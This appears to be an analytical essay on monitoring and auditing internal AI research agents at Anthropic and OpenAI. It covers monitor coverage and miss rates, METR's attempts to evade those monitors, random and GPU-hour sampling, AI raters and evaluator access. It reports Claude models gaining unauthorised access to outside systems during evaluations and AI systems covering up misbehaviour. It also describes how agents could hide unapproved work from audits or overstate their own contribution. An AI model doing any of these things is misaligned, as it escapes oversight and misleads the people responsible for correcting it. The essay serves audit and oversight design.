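According to Anthropic figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks all their actions before they take effect, usually within seconds. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions Anthropic analysed that month. A separate offline system examines what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people.

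People could not have done the monitor's job. Even at ten seconds each, checking a billion decisions would take 2.8 million hours, a month of full-time work for more than 17,000 people.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the offline system flags one or two in every 1,000 transcripts. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see at most about one in a million.

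Automated coverage of the main platform is therefore very high, by Anthropic's account. Coverage elsewhere is less complete. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, reports that the company had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of its internal use of frontier agents.

The figures don't show how much the monitors miss. A rate of one in 47,000 means about 21,000 blocked decisions in the month. The rate would be the same if the monitors had stopped all of 21,000 harmful actions, stopped half of 42,000, or blocked mostly harmless actions. The monitors also look mainly for threats, so they would probably let through an unrequested experiment made up of permitted actions.

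Companies can estimate how much they miss by writing synthetic transcripts that contain harmful actions and checking whether their monitors flag them. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI both do this, but argues that outsiders still can't judge the whole system from what the companies publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many reach a human reviewer after later filtering. If the monitors flagged 90% and the filters then discarded half of those, reviewers would see only 45% of the transcripts.

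Outsiders can also test the monitors by trying to evade them. In March 2026, METR reported that a member of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI. These tests show that gaps exist, but they don't measure how often agents get past the monitors in ordinary work.

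Anthropic has also documented a transcript search that missed an incident. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, which it had found by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while assembling files to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

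The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is only moderately reassuring, because a search that caught three quarters of such incidents would still have a 32% chance of finding all four (0.75⁴), and by then the company knew what it was looking for.

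### Checking jobs at random

Monitors send people the cases that look worst, so those cases can't show how common errors are among the rest. A random sample can. If a share *p* of jobs is misattributed and an auditor checks *n* jobs chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one misattributed job is

chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The number of checks needed for a 95% chance rises quickly as errors become rarer. The last column assumes that each check takes 20 minutes:

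| Share of jobs misattributed | Checks needed | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10,000 |

The number of checks an auditor needs hardly depends on how many jobs the cluster receives. If all 299 jobs checked were correctly attributed, the auditor could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, whether the sample came from 50,000 jobs or from the seven million that Harvard's cluster received in under four weeks. On Harvard's cluster, though, 1% would still be about 70,000 jobs.

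Random checks are therefore a good way to find out whether an organisation's labels are generally reliable, but not to look for a rare disaster. To have a 95% chance of finding something that happens in one transcript in a million, people would have to read about three million transcripts. An organisation needs automated monitors to find events that rare, even though the monitors are imperfect.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If 1% of jobs are misattributed, an auditor who recognises only half of the misattributed jobs they check would need 598 checks instead of 299 to have the same chance of finding one. The auditor should sample from the scheduler's list of jobs, because an agent's own log may leave some out. The sample should also be drawn after the records can no longer be changed, so that an agent can't alter the entries chosen for checking.

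### Sampling by GPU-hours

A sample of jobs can miss most of the compute. A cluster might run 100,000 jobs in a month, of which 99,000 are short tests that use 100,000 GPU-hours in total and 1,000 are long runs that use 100 GPU-hours each. If 100 of the long runs are misattributed, only 0.1% of the jobs are wrong, but they account for 5% of the compute. An auditor who picks jobs at random needs to check about 2,995 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

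If the auditor instead picks GPU-hours at random from all 200,000 and examines the job each one belongs to, 59 checks are enough. A 100-hour run is then 100 times as likely to be picked as a one-hour test. Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme uses the same principle to choose which projects a company must describe.

Sampling by GPU-hours suits any question about totals, such as how much of a budget went to an approved direction. It also makes the records harder to game. If an auditor samples by job, an agent can lower the chance of detection by packing its unapproved work into a few large jobs. This doesn't help if the auditor samples by GPU-hour, because the chance of detection then depends only on how much compute the unapproved work used.

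Sampling by job is better when a small job could matter as much as a large one. An agent's first test of a new idea might run for two minutes, and an auditor who sampled by GPU-hours would almost never see it. Operators who want to know both where their compute went and when their agents changed direction could split their checks between the two methods.

### What an auditor needs to judge one entry

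Suppose the sample includes a job of 24 GPU-hours that Ana's agent tagged as classifier work. The Slurm entry confirms only the hours and the account, so to check the tag, the auditor also needs the code, settings and data that the job used.

To decide whether Ana asked for the experiment, the auditor has to compare her brief with the transcript from before the submission and any hypothesis the agent registered. If the brief is vague, the auditor may have to ask her.

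Some of this evidence will often be missing, and the auditor should count the affected jobs separately. If 269 of 299 jobs are correct and nobody can judge the other 30, the auditor has found no errors, but up to 10% of the sample could be wrong. If the auditor dropped those 30 and reported a perfect score, the organisation would benefit from losing its records.

### Letting models read the records

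AI readers are attractive because they could examine every job in this way. They could probably also tell the blur test from the error predictor by reading the code. Hardware measurements usually can't distinguish the two.

Anthropic has used its own models to summarise records of its research for its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint reports that Anthropic built the index by examining internal work records, including Slack messages and other documentation. Claude rated the work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic counts work at AL4 as led by Claude.

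By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The index shows that an organisation can turn a large body of records into a usable number, but it measures how people and Claude divided the work, not which research directions the work served. Claude could have led the same 26% of Anthropic's research whether the agents stuck to their briefs or drifted from them. A model could sort the same kinds of records by research direction, but using a model as the rater would raise the same problems.

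The most obvious problem with using an AI rater is that it may share the agent's errors. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If an agent and a rater each missed 5% of problems independently, only 0.25% would get past both. If they were the same model and missed the same problems, 5% would still get past both.

Even a rater that shares none of the agent's weaknesses can go wrong, because it may be reading the agent's own account of what it did. Models also miss dangerous actions more often in very long transcripts than in short ones. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that organisations should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

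If Claude overstated its own contribution in both months, the 26% would be too high, but that constant bias alone would hardly explain the index's rise from less than 1%. The comparison would be weaker if Anthropic had changed the rater between the two months, or if agents had begun to write more of the records the rater read.

### Checking the rater

The simplest check is to have people rate a random sample without seeing the model's answers. Suppose Claude rates 300 tasks and decides that AI led 78 of them, or 26%. People agree on 66 of those and add nine that Claude had rated lower, for a total of 75, or 25%. The published share would be nearly right, although Claude had misjudged 21 of the 300 tasks. That accuracy might be good enough for tracking the pace of automation, but not for deciding whether a particular agent had ignored its instructions.

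Human raters need more than the model's summary. Reading only the agent's log can also mislead them. People who supervised the work would know more about it, but they might not want to admit how little they did themselves.

A model from another developer might make different mistakes from Claude's. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes a partial precedent from 2025, when the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models were at least as well aligned as its own models, but that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models showed some concerning behaviour, especially around misuse.

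That exercise didn't require either company to open its research records. Companies would be much less willing to send raw transcripts to a competitor, but they could avoid this by running another developer's downloadable model on their own machines. Different models may still share some errors, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Both models would also read the same log, so the second would offer little protection against a convincing false entry.

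Outside evaluators with access to the raw records could choose their own sample, open the code and transcripts behind each entry, and compare their ratings with Claude's. Apollo Research (2026), which itself evaluates models, argues that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify companies' safety claims about loss of control.

### The access evaluators have received

By mid-October, one organisation, METR, had begun to receive roughly the access that Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators in September.

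The two sides first had to negotiate over publication. Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and one source said the company's position had shifted by 8 October.

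Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

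Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator can examine | What it can publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a narrowly defined question | only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| 2 | more information | findings without approval, subject to redactions it can challenge | none named |
| 3 | roughly what an employee can see | similar to level 2 | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. In October, that partnership was still at an early stage, and talks with Hugging Face and others were continuing.

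METR's new access goes well beyond what it had earlier in the year. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February risk report, lists the non-public evidence behind METR's previous review. That evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator who relies on such evidence depends on the company to choose and describe it, while one who can use the internal systems may notice something the company didn't think to mention.

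The remaining limits could obstruct an audit of compute. A job that tests a new network design is hard to judge without seeing the design, and the ban on access to model architecture might prevent METR from opening the code. Without customer data, METR would also find it harder to check whether a company had trained on its customers' conversations.

Readers outside the company see less than METR does. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. For example, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that its report on Anthropic's research speed appeared without some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. The public can't check those findings and has to rely on METR's judgment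 of them.

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs. He argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. In his experience, two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

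Krell is right that such a team can't read everything, and it could easily miss a rare and serious incident. But if the auditors checked jobs at random instead of looking wherever they had time, the result would apply to the whole list of jobs, including areas they had never visited. At 20 minutes each, 299 random checks would take six people about two days. It would be harder to ensure that METR is free to draw the sample itself and can see enough to judge each entry.

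Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which also raises concerns about independence. The companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. The Indian Express reports that the measures under discussion include having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That restriction would make it harder for one team to apply the same standard to several companies' records.

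Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share their most sensitive metrics only with governments or third-party auditors. An audit's error rate doesn't have to be restricted in this way. METR, for example, could report that it had checked 299 randomly chosen jobs, found four with the wrong purpose and been unable to judge 20, without revealing what any of the experiments were about.
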